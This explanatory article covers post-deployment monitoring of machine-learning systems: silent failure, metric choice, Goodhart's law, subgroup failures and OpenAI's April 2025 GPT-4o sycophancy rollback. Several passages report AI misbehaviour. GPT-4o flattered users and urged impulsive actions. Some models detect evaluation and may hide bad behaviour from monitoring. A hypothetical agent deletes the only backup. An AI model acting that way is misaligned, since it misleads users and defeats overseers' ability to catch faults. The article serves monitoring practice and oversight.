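# Common failures in monitoring machine-learning systems after deployment

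## What it takes to monitor a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has fitted to past data. For example, a model may take a hospital patient's record and return the chance that the patient will get worse in the next day or two. The model is part of a machine-learning system, which also includes the software that gathers and prepares the data, the servers, the screen that shows the result, and the people who act on it. One organisation (the developer) may build the model and another (the deployer) may use it.

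Post-deployment monitoring means measuring the system's behaviour and effects once it is in real use, and acting on the findings. A hospital that charts its model's errors every month but changes nothing when they double does not meet this definition.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers usually test a model on past cases that they kept out of its training. These tests can give them good reason not to release a model, but can't guarantee that it will work well after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce all the ways people will use a system. Many AI systems, especially those that generate text, can respond differently to the same request,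 so one good answer in a test doesn't mean the next will be good. Some models have even detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

A simple prediction model gives the same score for the same record every time, and no one suspects it of behaving differently during tests, but its performance can still decline after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a literature review led from Monash University in Australia, lists what can go wrong. The incoming data may change (input drift), or the relationship between the data and the outcome may change even though the data look the same (concept drift). Data quality may decline. Another system that the model depends on may fail, or an update to one component may disrupt another. The model's outputs can also influence the data it later receives.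 Tests done before release measure performance before any of these problems has occurred, so their results may not hold later.

### Silent failure

Operators of ordinary software monitor response time, availability, machine load and error rate. These measures detect crashes but not silent failures, in which a system keeps running without errors while its decisions get worse.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to score 10,000 patients a month, 500 of whom deteriorate. The model flags 400 of these 500 patients and 950 of the 9,500 who do not deteriorate.

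| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,550 out of 9,500, or 90%. The two are calculated from separate groups, patients who deteriorate and patients who do not, so one can fall while the other stays the same.

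Suppose this happens, and sensitivity drops to 60% while specificity stays the same. The model now flags 300 of the 500 and misses 200, twice as many as before. Everything the IT department monitors looks normal, because 10,000 records went in and 10,000 valid scores came out on time. The number of flags falls only about 7%, from 1,350 to 1,250, which a quiet month might explain. To detect the drop in sensitivity, the hospital has to compare the flags with what happened to the patients (the ground truth), which it learns only some time after the prediction (label delay).

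A system can get much worse without an error message, mainly because a model will turn almost any number into a score. If a laboratory starts to report a blood value in a different unit, the model may receive a figure ten times too large and still compute a score as usual. Naveed and colleagues describe five layers in which trouble can start: data preparation, the model, the servers, the application in which people use the result, and, in systems where a language model plans steps and operates tools, an "agentic" layer that runs those steps. An error in data preparation can pass through a working model and become noticeable only in the application. Of the 94 sources they reviewed, none covered all five layers, and only eight covered four.

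Nobody knows how common silent failure is, because silent failures go unnoticed. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint from a survey of 91 people who work with such systems. Among all respondents, 58% monitored their systems and had met problems in operation, 19% monitored and had met none, 10% had met problems without monitoring, and 11% reported neither. So about three quarters of those who monitored had met problems, compared with just under half of those who did not. Perhaps those who did not monitor missed some of their problems. But problems may also have led the others to start monitoring, or the unmonitored systems may have been simpler, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

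### The six stages

In their literature review, Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil every later stage.

The Define stage begins with knowing what the system is for, what would count as a failure, and whom a failure would hurt. It produces a specification of the metrics to track, the rules the data must satisfy (an age between 0 and 120, say), a baseline for comparison, and the thresholds at which a metric counts as bad. These choices matter as much as the measurement. If the hospital's sensitivity is 76% one month against a baseline of 80%, a tolerance of three points triggers an alert, but a tolerance of five does not. Practitioners find this stage hard. One participant told Rao and colleagues, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and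 how."

The Observe step uses the specification and the running system to produce evidence. Engineers add code that records signals from each component, traces individual requests through the whole system, or logs the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital would store each patient's data, score and flag, and later add whether the patient deteriorated. Engineers must still judge what this evidence means, because they may learn from it that this year's patients are older than last year's without learning whether the model serves them any worse.

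The detect stage turns evidence into candidate findings. Statistical tests check whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain, and distance measures quantify how far apart they are. Fixed rules and thresholds catch values outside set limits. Developers can also train a second model to spot anomalies, have a language model grade the outputs, or compare results between parts of the population. Naveed and colleagues warn that these methods cannot replace one another because they supply different kinds of evidence. For instance, detecting that the patients have become older does not establish the cause of the change or its consequences.

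Notifying means getting a finding to a person. An alert reaches people without their having to check for it, but a report or dashboard is useful only if somebody opens it.

The analysis stage starts from the alert, the logs and whatever the investigators know about the setting. It should end in a judgement about whether the problem is real, how serious it is and where it came from. In the hospital, this is when somebody traces the odd scores to the laboratory's new unit. People still do most of the work of analysing problems and defining monitors, while software does most of the detecting and alerting.

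The Respond stage uses the diagnosis to change the system. The hospital could repair the data, return to an earlier version of the model (a rollback), retrain the model on newer cases, or restrict its use for a while. Naveed and colleagues count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or sets a change in motion, so an alert alone does not qualify. The automated responses in their sources were mainly retraining the model and enforcing guardrails, which block or mask unacceptable output. Neither fixes every fault. If the hospital retrained its model without noticing the new unit, it would be fitting the model to faulty figures when it should have repaired the data feed. After any successful change, the work returns to the first stage, because a baseline from the old model may not suit the new one.

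### What there is to measure

Whoever defines the monitoring needs some idea of what is worth measuring, and NIST has published two lists that help. One concerns the qualities that a system should have. It comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The relevant chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven trustworthiness characteristics, which in plain words come to this:

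- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from disruption.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out what it does and who answers for it.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it arrived at an output and what the output means.
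- Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: those in charge look for unjust differences in treatment and keep them in check.

A system can do well on some of these characteristics and badly on others. NIST calls a system that is accurate but opaque undesirable, and likewise one that is highly secure but unfair. It adds that a developer may see the characteristics differently from a deployer. In the hospital's case, the company that built the model may think first of its accuracy, while the hospital may think first of whether a doctor can explain a flag to a family.

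The wording of NIST's framework may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and the agency has announced that it is revising the framework.

The other list describes kinds of monitoring work. Rao and colleagues drew up six categories from what practitioners and published papers discussed:

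- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? The hospital's sensitivity and specificity belong here.
- Operational: does it deliver a steady service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people and the system work together, and is its output clear and of good quality?
- Security: where is it open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it keep to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
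- Large-scale impacts: what wide effects does it have downstream, and do they promote human flourishing?

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not match the seven characteristics one to one. Fairness is the clearest case, because it is one of the characteristics but no category carries its name. A hospital that gave each category to a different team would have to decide which team should compare the model's results between groups of patients, or the comparison would probably not be made.

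### The evidence and its limits

The NIST report, the Monash-led review and the survey of practitioners are also among the broadest sources on monitoring in practice, but they can support different claims.

Rao and colleagues collected expert opinion through three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. (They put the total at over 250, though these figures add up to 216.) They also gathered 87 papers by starting with 23 and following citations, with June 2025 as the cut-off, then sorted the remarks and excerpts by theme. This method is good for identifying what kinds of difficulty exist but poor for estimating how common each one is, because it counts remarks or papers. It also doesn't test any remedy. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations are near-verbatim at best. The report leans towards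 generative AI, although they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that research has neglected human factors.

The literature review by Naveed and colleagues is broader. They have submitted it to a journal of the ACM, the computing society, and the manuscript is dated November 2026. Their search returned 7,186 records. Screening left 60, and following citations added 34, for a total of 94. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are "grey literature", such as preprints, company reports and websites. The websites of monitoring tools make up 39 of the 94. Sixteen sources report on practice, and the other 78 present an approach or a tool. The review's most useful finding is about how well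 the approaches and tools in these 78 sources have been tested.

| Evaluation reported | Academic | Grey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only claims | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

The academic sources report testing far more often than the grey literature does. A third of them report a test in live use, and only three report no test at all. Nearly all of the 45 untested claims come from the grey literature, which includes vendors' websites, where one would not expect to find a careful trial. This does not establish that the tools fail, but it does mean that a deployer choosing among them will often have little to go on except the vendor's word. The problem is worst for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources are grey. Nine live evaluations out of 78 is also a rather low number given that approaches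 with no sign of use by practitioners or in real deployments had already been excluded.

The review itself has weaknesses. It did not grade the quality of its sources or check their claims. After a trial run on ten sources, two reviewers each extracted data from half of the total, so differences in their judgement may have affected the counts. The review covered only sources in English, and its Google search was limited to the first 200 results.

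For the survey, Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 practitioners through social media and direct messages, and paid another 30 through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They dropped two poor responses, leaving 91. Most respondents came from three countries, Pakistan (35%), Australia (23%) and the United States (20%). These figures add up to 78%, though the paper elsewhere gives a combined total of 85%. Two thirds of respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, and just over half had at most three years' experience with machine learning, so the results may not apply well to a bank or hospital group with hundreds of models. The respondents were anonymous, and nobody could verify their descriptions of their own experience. Only 34%, or about 31 people, answered the question about the challenges of monitoring, so each percentage from that question is based on a handful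 of answers.

The survey also doesn't provide an independent check on the review, since all five of its authors are among the review's seven. It is still the most direct of the three on what practitioners run into day to day, but respondents could report only the failures that somebody had noticed, and a larger sample would not change that.

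## Watching only technical metrics

In the Define stage, a team may specify only technical metrics (such as response time, error rate and accuracy), which measure the software or the model itself. The team can then miss harm its system does, even if it collects evidence carefully and follows up every alert, because the specification doesn't include that harm.

### Good numbers from a harmful system

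Uptime (the share of time that a system is available) and latency (the time it takes to respond) do not measure what the answers say. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers a question about one customer's loan with details from another customer's file, or offers a repayment holiday that the bank does not have. In either case, if the answer arrives within a second as valid text, the server records a success.

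Checking the answers is not always enough either. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agentic system may reach a correct result through an unsafe action. For example, an assistant might free up disk space, as its user wanted, by deleting the only backup.

Accuracy compares a model's output with what happened, but it can mislead because people act on predictions, and their actions can make them come true. In an invented example, a model predicts which of 1,000 patients will die even if they receive an intensive treatment, and it flags 200. At first the hospital treats everyone. Then the doctors start to withhold the treatment from flagged patients because they believe it would be wasted on them.

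| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Deaths among the 800 others | 80 | 80 |
| All deaths | 180 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 67% |
| Specificity | 88% | 95% |

A model's sensitivity and specificity can both rise when more patients die. Suppose a model predicts that 60 patients will die, but they survive because they receive a treatment. If they lose the treatment and die, those 60 false alarms become correct predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally describes a set of models whose use harms a group of patients, but which still separate those who will have the outcome from those who won't.

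If the model gave the flagged patients a 50% chance of dying, a check of calibration, the match between predicted chances and observed frequencies, would reveal the gap between that prediction and the observed 80%. However, the same paper shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because its use has changed nothing. If doctors used the model well and saved lives, the death rate would fall below the prediction. A team that treats every loss of calibration as a fault would therefore penalise helpful models as well as harmful ones. The hospital has to look at what happened to the patients and ask what would have happened under different treatment.

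### Why teams settle for these metrics

Some teams watch only technical metrics partly because these are easy to collect. Servers commonly log response times and errors anyway, and a program can compare this month's inputs with last month's without any data on outcomes. But to find out whether a chatbot misled a customer, somebody has to read the conversation or ask the customer.

Monitoring tools also make some metrics easier to watch than others, because their standard charts need no work beyond installing the tool. But standard charts can't be the whole explanation. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tool or one they had built themselves.

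Another reason is that other qualities often lack an agreed measure. Among the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, nine report a lack of accepted monitoring standards, and only two offer ways to address it, mainly checklists and process frameworks. Ten report difficulty connecting technical metrics to business results, and three address that. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that every use case computed its metrics differently, which kept their organisation from building a shared monitoring platform.

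The figures differ for responsible AI, which covers fairness and ethics. Only four sources report gaps there, while 17 offer some way of monitoring it. Measures of fairness and harmful content evidently exist, but Naveed and colleagues list their adoption by practitioners as an open problem. Teams that don't monitor these qualities therefore have less reason to blame a lack of measures than they do for some other qualities.

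Leest and colleagues ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, and asked them to walk through real incidents. The table lists some of the items participants said their teams captured systematically.

| What the team measures | Example | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Share of positive predictions | 6 |
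| Inputs as the model receives them | Share of missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | Intervention rate | 4 |
| Outcomes | Conversion rate | 4 |
| Running of the model | Latency | 3 |

Four of the seven groups tracked outcomes as well as technical metrics. But an outcome such as the conversion rate (for example, the share of visitors who buy) measures success for the business, and a shop can raise it by misleading people. Teams also found it hard to connect such outcomes with the model. A new model's effect is usually small, and the rest of the system and the market keep changing at the same time, so when sales rise by half a percent, nobody knows whether the model caused it.

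None of the captured items in the full catalogue concerns privacy, security or whether people understood the output. This is limited evidence of neglect, because Leest and colleagues asked open questions about monitoring instead of going through a checklist, and another department may have been monitoring these areas. The study covered only six organisations, so its counts are also weak evidence of how common each practice is elsewhere.

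### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues named two general mechanisms as major challenges in choosing metrics. One is the streetlight effect, which means searching where data are readily available instead of where the problem is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who loses his keys in a dark park and searches under the streetlight because he can see better there.

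Drift provides an example. Input drift is one of the properties that the sources in the Monash-led review monitor most often, while concept drift appears in only two of them, fewer than any other property. The difference in effort is large. A hospital can detect input drift from the patient records alone, but to detect concept drift it has to learn what happened to the patients. If a new drug means that the same blood values no longer precede a crisis, the chart of inputs stays flat while the model's flags become wrong. (The count of two probably exaggerates the neglect, because a team that tracks predictive performance would see the effects of concept drift without using the term.)

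Goodhart's law, as Rao and colleagues quote it, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." A company might, for example, judge its support chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 conversations end this way in the first month. The chatbot solved the problem in 540 of them, and the customer gave up in the other 60. The measure is a decent proxy for solved problems, because 90% of the conversations it counts ended with the problem solved.

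Management then sets a target for the metric, and the team hides the link to a human two menus deeper. Now 800 of 1,000 conversations end without a transfer, 560 with a solution and 240 with the customer giving up. The metric has risen from 60% to 80%, almost entirely because four times as many customers gave up. Nobody falsified anything, but the metric was a useful proxy for solved problems only as long as nobody was trying to raise it, because the easiest way to raise it had little to do with solving problems.

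A team can counter the streetlight effect by listing the harms before asking what data it has. This does little against Goodhart's law if managers then turn each new measure into a target. Keeping at least one measure out of everybody's targets and out of the model's training may help with that, because the measure remains an independent check.

### What the sources monitor

The properties that appear most often in the review by Naveed and colleagues are operational performance (latency, errors, cost and similar measures), input drift, safety, and prediction drift, which is a change in the pattern of the model's outputs. Data quality and predictive performance also receive considerable attention, while business impact and fairness receive less, and compliance even less.

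Safety is a partial exception to the pattern of watching only technical metrics. The review defines safety in terms of harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour by the model, so it largely concerns the system's outputs, and a source can score on safety without anyone following up what happened to a user. Most of the coverage of safety also comes from the grey literature, and a vendor's website is evidence that safety monitoring is for sale, but not that customers use it.

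Coverage of the five layers is uneven too. Most sources concentrate on the model, followed by data preparation, the application, the agentic layer and lastly the servers. Operational performance can still top the list of properties because teams measure latency and errors at several layers. No source covers all five layers, and neither does any of the 60 monitoring tools that Naveed and colleagues list. The five broadest tools cover four layers each. This gap matters less for simple prediction models, which have no agentic layer, so four layers could be the whole system. In agentic systems, the gap makes faults hard to trace.

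### What the workshops said about people

Rao and colleagues list six gaps and barriers under human factors, more than in any of their other five categories. Workshop participants thought that developers and deployers pay too little attention to the feedback loop in which using a system changes how people behave, which then changes what the system receives. One participant called part of this "interpretive drift" and asked how anyone could document it. A doctor who has seen a hundred correct flags may read the next one less critically than the first, and this would not change any metric computed from the model.

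Participants also wanted to know who the users are. A chatbot answer that helps a doctor may endanger a child, so knowing the user "changes the stakes," as one participant put it. Others asked how to monitor manipulative design, such as sycophancy, in which responses match what the user believes rather than what is true. They raised this in April and May 2025, just after the problem had appeared on a large scale at OpenAI.

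### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model that people used through ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it the following week and described what happened in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

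The short post attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. To train such a model, OpenAI has it write several responses to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and makes highly rated responses more likely in future. The balance between the signals therefore shapes the model's behaviour. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes that the changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

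Changing how much each signal counts can do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.6 and 0.8. If each signal counts for half, the honest response scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. If the thumbs ratings count for 70%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. The order flips when the weight on thumbs ratings passes 60%, though nobody has decided that flattery is good and neither signal's ratings have changed.

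OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem.

#### The decision to release

Before release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two responses, and patterns of use. The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI had now used the same kind of feedback to help train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

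Experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking with each new model, a practice the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of good metrics despite the testers' vague unease, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

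#### The monitoring after release

The monitoring went much better than the release decision. For two days after the release, OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

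Four days passed between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. That is quick for a problem with no error message, but OpenAI says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure can affect many people. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had little warning.

OpenAI doesn't say which signal was decisive on that Sunday, or give figures for the A/B test, so the case doesn't justify recommending any particular measure to other organisations. It also rests on the company's description of its own mistake. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. The second post does contain admissions that a company would have little reason to invent, above all that staff had voiced doubts before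 the release.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgement and A/B test results are good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let some users volunteer to test certain versions early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. Its first post had also described plans to give users more control over the chatbot's personality and to weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction.

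Nearly all of these measures apply before release or concern what OpenAI tells people. That makes sense, given where the worst mistake was. But OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. It does not commit in either post to tracking sycophancy specifically after a release.

### Signals for the other qualities

A team that wants to look beyond technical metrics can find at least one signal for each of the main qualities, though every signal has a blind spot. (Fairness requires comparisons between groups of people and has difficulties of its own.)

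The obvious safety metric is the number of responses that a guardrail blocks, but it is hard to interpret. If blocks fall from 200 a day to 100, there may be fewer dangerous requests, or people may have found wordings that get past the filter. The count also misses harm that involves no forbidden content, such as harm from flattering replies to ordinary users. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests similarly focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

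Some aspects of privacy can be measured. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, a conceptual conference paper by Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri (November 2024), suggests tracking the percentage of data that an organisation has anonymised, along with what it stores, where and for how long. But even when that percentage is high, someone may still be able to identify people in the data. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which warns that timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user, even if the user's identifier reveals nothing. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed the sensitive material in sexually explicit storytelling.

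A security team can count the attacks it detects and stops, but not those that succeed unnoticed, which matter most. Some organisations lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system. Advanced models may also behave differently when they are aware of monitoring, as they may during tests, and Rao and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as the only barrier specific to security. If it occurs, a record with no incidents could mean either that the model behaved well or that it hid its bad behaviour.

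Attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, are a statistical signal for explainability. If blood pressure contributed most to the hospital model's predictions last year and the patient's postcode contributes most now, a chart of the scores would show the change, and somebody should investigate. But the chart can stay steady even when doctors don't understand any of the model's flags. To measure understanding, the hospital would have to ask doctors to explain some flags in their own words and compare their explanations with what the model did.

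Many companies would use a survey to measure effects on users. A workshop participant warned that people ignore automated pop-up surveys, or that only the unhappy respond. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users respond and 150 of them are unhappy. If all the users who didn't respond are content, 1.5% of all users are unhappy. If they are all unhappy, the figure is 99.5%. The survey alone can't narrow this range. The company would learn more by interviewing a small random sample of users, provided that most of them agree to talk. Even then, people can report only the effects they notice, and someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may be satisfied with it.

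### Can everything be measured?

Some qualities may resist measurement, and bad numbers may be worse than none because people trust them. Kemell and colleagues accept that much of AI ethics consists of broad design decisions that people make early in development. For example, a hospital can't use monitoring to decide whether it should rank its patients by risk of death at all. Kemell and colleagues also argue that other ethical qualities can be monitored, and that monitoring already commonly covers some of them, such as accuracy and robustness.

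A trained person's judgement is evidence even where no good metric exists. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong when the evaluations and the A/B test had not revealed it. However, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every version, OpenAI can learn little from their unease, and acting on it each time would block every release. An organisation could check how reliable its testers' judgements are by recording them before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards. It would also have to ask the testers what exactly feels off, and their answers may suggest something to measure.

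### Monitoring can invade privacy

The other objection, privacy, is harder to answer. To learn whether a chatbot misleads or endangers people, a person or program has to examine what they told it, which may include details of their health or marriage, or their employer's secrets. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that models will increasingly handle private information as their use spreads to settings such as therapy apps. A safety team for such an app would most need to see the conversations that users especially want to keep from strangers.

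A common compromise is to publish only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models, and Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Summaries can leave out rare problems. Suppose a tool examines a million conversations and reports only topics that occur in at least 1,000 of them. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a certain drug in 400 conversations, the report omits the topic. The company could find it by lowering the threshold to 100, but smaller groups make it easier to identify the people in them.

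Other monitoring tools keep the detail but restrict it to the organisation that runs the system, relying on its other safeguards to protect the data. This allows a closer look, but outside researchers can't check the result, and users have to trust the organisation with everything they typed. Some tools hosted by outside vendors also require the deployer to send its data elsewhere, which may breach the deployer's own privacy policy. Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, ten report difficulties with privacy and six address them, mostly with access controls, logs for compliance and audit trails. These measures help control who sees the data after it is collected, but how to collect prompts and responses without exposing people remains an open problem.

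The privacy objection is strongest against recording everything in case it proves useful, which many signals don't require. A hospital can compute a model's sensitivity from records it already holds for treatment, and a team can count blocked responses without keeping their text. If someone does have to read conversations, the team can decide beforehand which harm to look for, read a small sample, remove names and delete the copies after a fixed time. A small sample will miss some rare cases, but without any monitoring, privacy breaches can go unnoticed. If the bank's chatbot is giving out details from other customers' files, the bank will probably learn of it only when a customer complains.

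## Averages that hide failures in smaller groups

A hospital can measure the right thing and still miss a serious failure if it computes only one figure for all its patients. Each group affects that figure in proportion to its number of cases, so a small group has little effect. Suppose 20 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month belong to one ethnic minority. If the model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% for them and stays the same for everyone else, overall sensitivity falls by only 1.2 percentage points.

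| | Cases a month | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 20 | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 480 | 384 (80%) | 384 (80%) |
| All patients | 500 | 400 (80%) | 394 (78.8%) |

The model now misses 10 of the group's patients a month instead of 4, but overall sensitivity falls by only 1.2 percentage points. That is less than the typical chance variation in the monthly figure, its standard error, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points. Even if the model missed 19 of the group's 20 patients, overall sensitivity would be 77%, still within a tolerance of three points.

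*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Doctors might reasonably ignore a two-point difference, but it could come from a 20-point drop in accuracy for a tenth of the patients.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models to predict complications after surgery at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In the first test, the pneumonia model had an overall sensitivity of 72%, but its sensitivity was about 18 points lower for women than for men. Women made up less than 8% of the cases, so the overall figure was close to the men's. The size of the gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1 to 34 points), and part of it may come from using one cut-off for everybody. Women had pneumonia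 less often, and a model that gives them lower scores will miss more of their cases but raise fewer false alarms. Specificity was nine points higher for women, which fits this explanation.

### Too few cases to test

Computing sensitivity separately for each group works well for detecting large changes, but less well for smaller ones. If the hospital investigates whenever the model flags 12 or fewer of the minority group's 20 cases, it has an 87% chance of catching the fall to 50% in the first month, and it would have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If sensitivity falls only to 70%, the hospital has a 23% chance of catching it in a given month.

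How many cases would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 70%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm? The standard formula for a one-sided test gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109,

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. The hospital as a whole sees 109 cases in about a week, but the minority group takes five and a half months to produce them. In that time the model misses about 11 more of the group's patients than it would have at 80%. A group with five cases a month would need almost two years. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume the hospital knows that the old sensitivity was exactly 80%.

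In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) describe a procedure for auditing clinical models, which they tested on synthetic data. They note that only patients who deteriorate count towards the 109. If 5% of the minority group's patients deteriorate, its 20 cases come from 400 patients, and a dashboard that shows the 400 makes the sample look much larger than it is.

For the smallest groups, no result can be conclusive. Even at its old sensitivity, the model would miss a group's only case 20% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for a related measure, the share of each group that receives an unfavourable prediction.

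Failing to find a statistically significant difference between groups does not show that a model works equally well for them. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ran for 90 days in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia without showing its alerts to clinicians. It detected 73% of 99 crises at least an hour ahead. Sensitivity was 83% for white patients and 57% for Black patients. The difference had a P value of 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the paper reports that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

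The data do not support that statement. The confidence interval for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%, so the model may work almost as well for them as for white patients, or it may miss two thirds of their crises. Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge that the small numbers limited their tests and call for more testing over a longer period. They also left out groups with fewer than 10 crises.

Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons why an audit finds no disparity: none exists, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The printed result looks the same in all three cases, so *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as unresolved if it is too small to test, and publishing its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If people suspect harm in such a group, they can examine how the decision procedure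 works, which inputs it uses and what staff do in practice.

Evidence about the source of a disparity can also mislead. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic that looks for inputs through which a disparity may arise. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong inputs to examine, it identified none of the 48 disparities that came from the model, and its output did not indicate that it had failed.

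### Getting more out of few cases

The hospital could pool six months of data to get 120 cases from the minority group, enough for the test above. But if sensitivity fell from 80% to 50% two months ago, the six-month figure would still be 70%, because it averages four months at 80% with two at 50%. Combining the group with similar groups has the same drawback, because it again averages the group's results with those of other patients.

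Running more tests produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to new data each month, has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Testing 20 groups once has a 64% chance of raising at least one if the results are independent. Teams that test hundreds of input features have the same problem. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the test for each of the 20 groups has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Detecting the fall to 70% then requires about 228 cases instead of 109, which takes more than eleven months to collect for the minority group.

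The usual corrections also work poorly for repeated monitoring, because successive tests often reuse much of the same data. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead uses simulations to choose a threshold that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm low. A hospital would have to do this with its own data. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set did not transfer to another.

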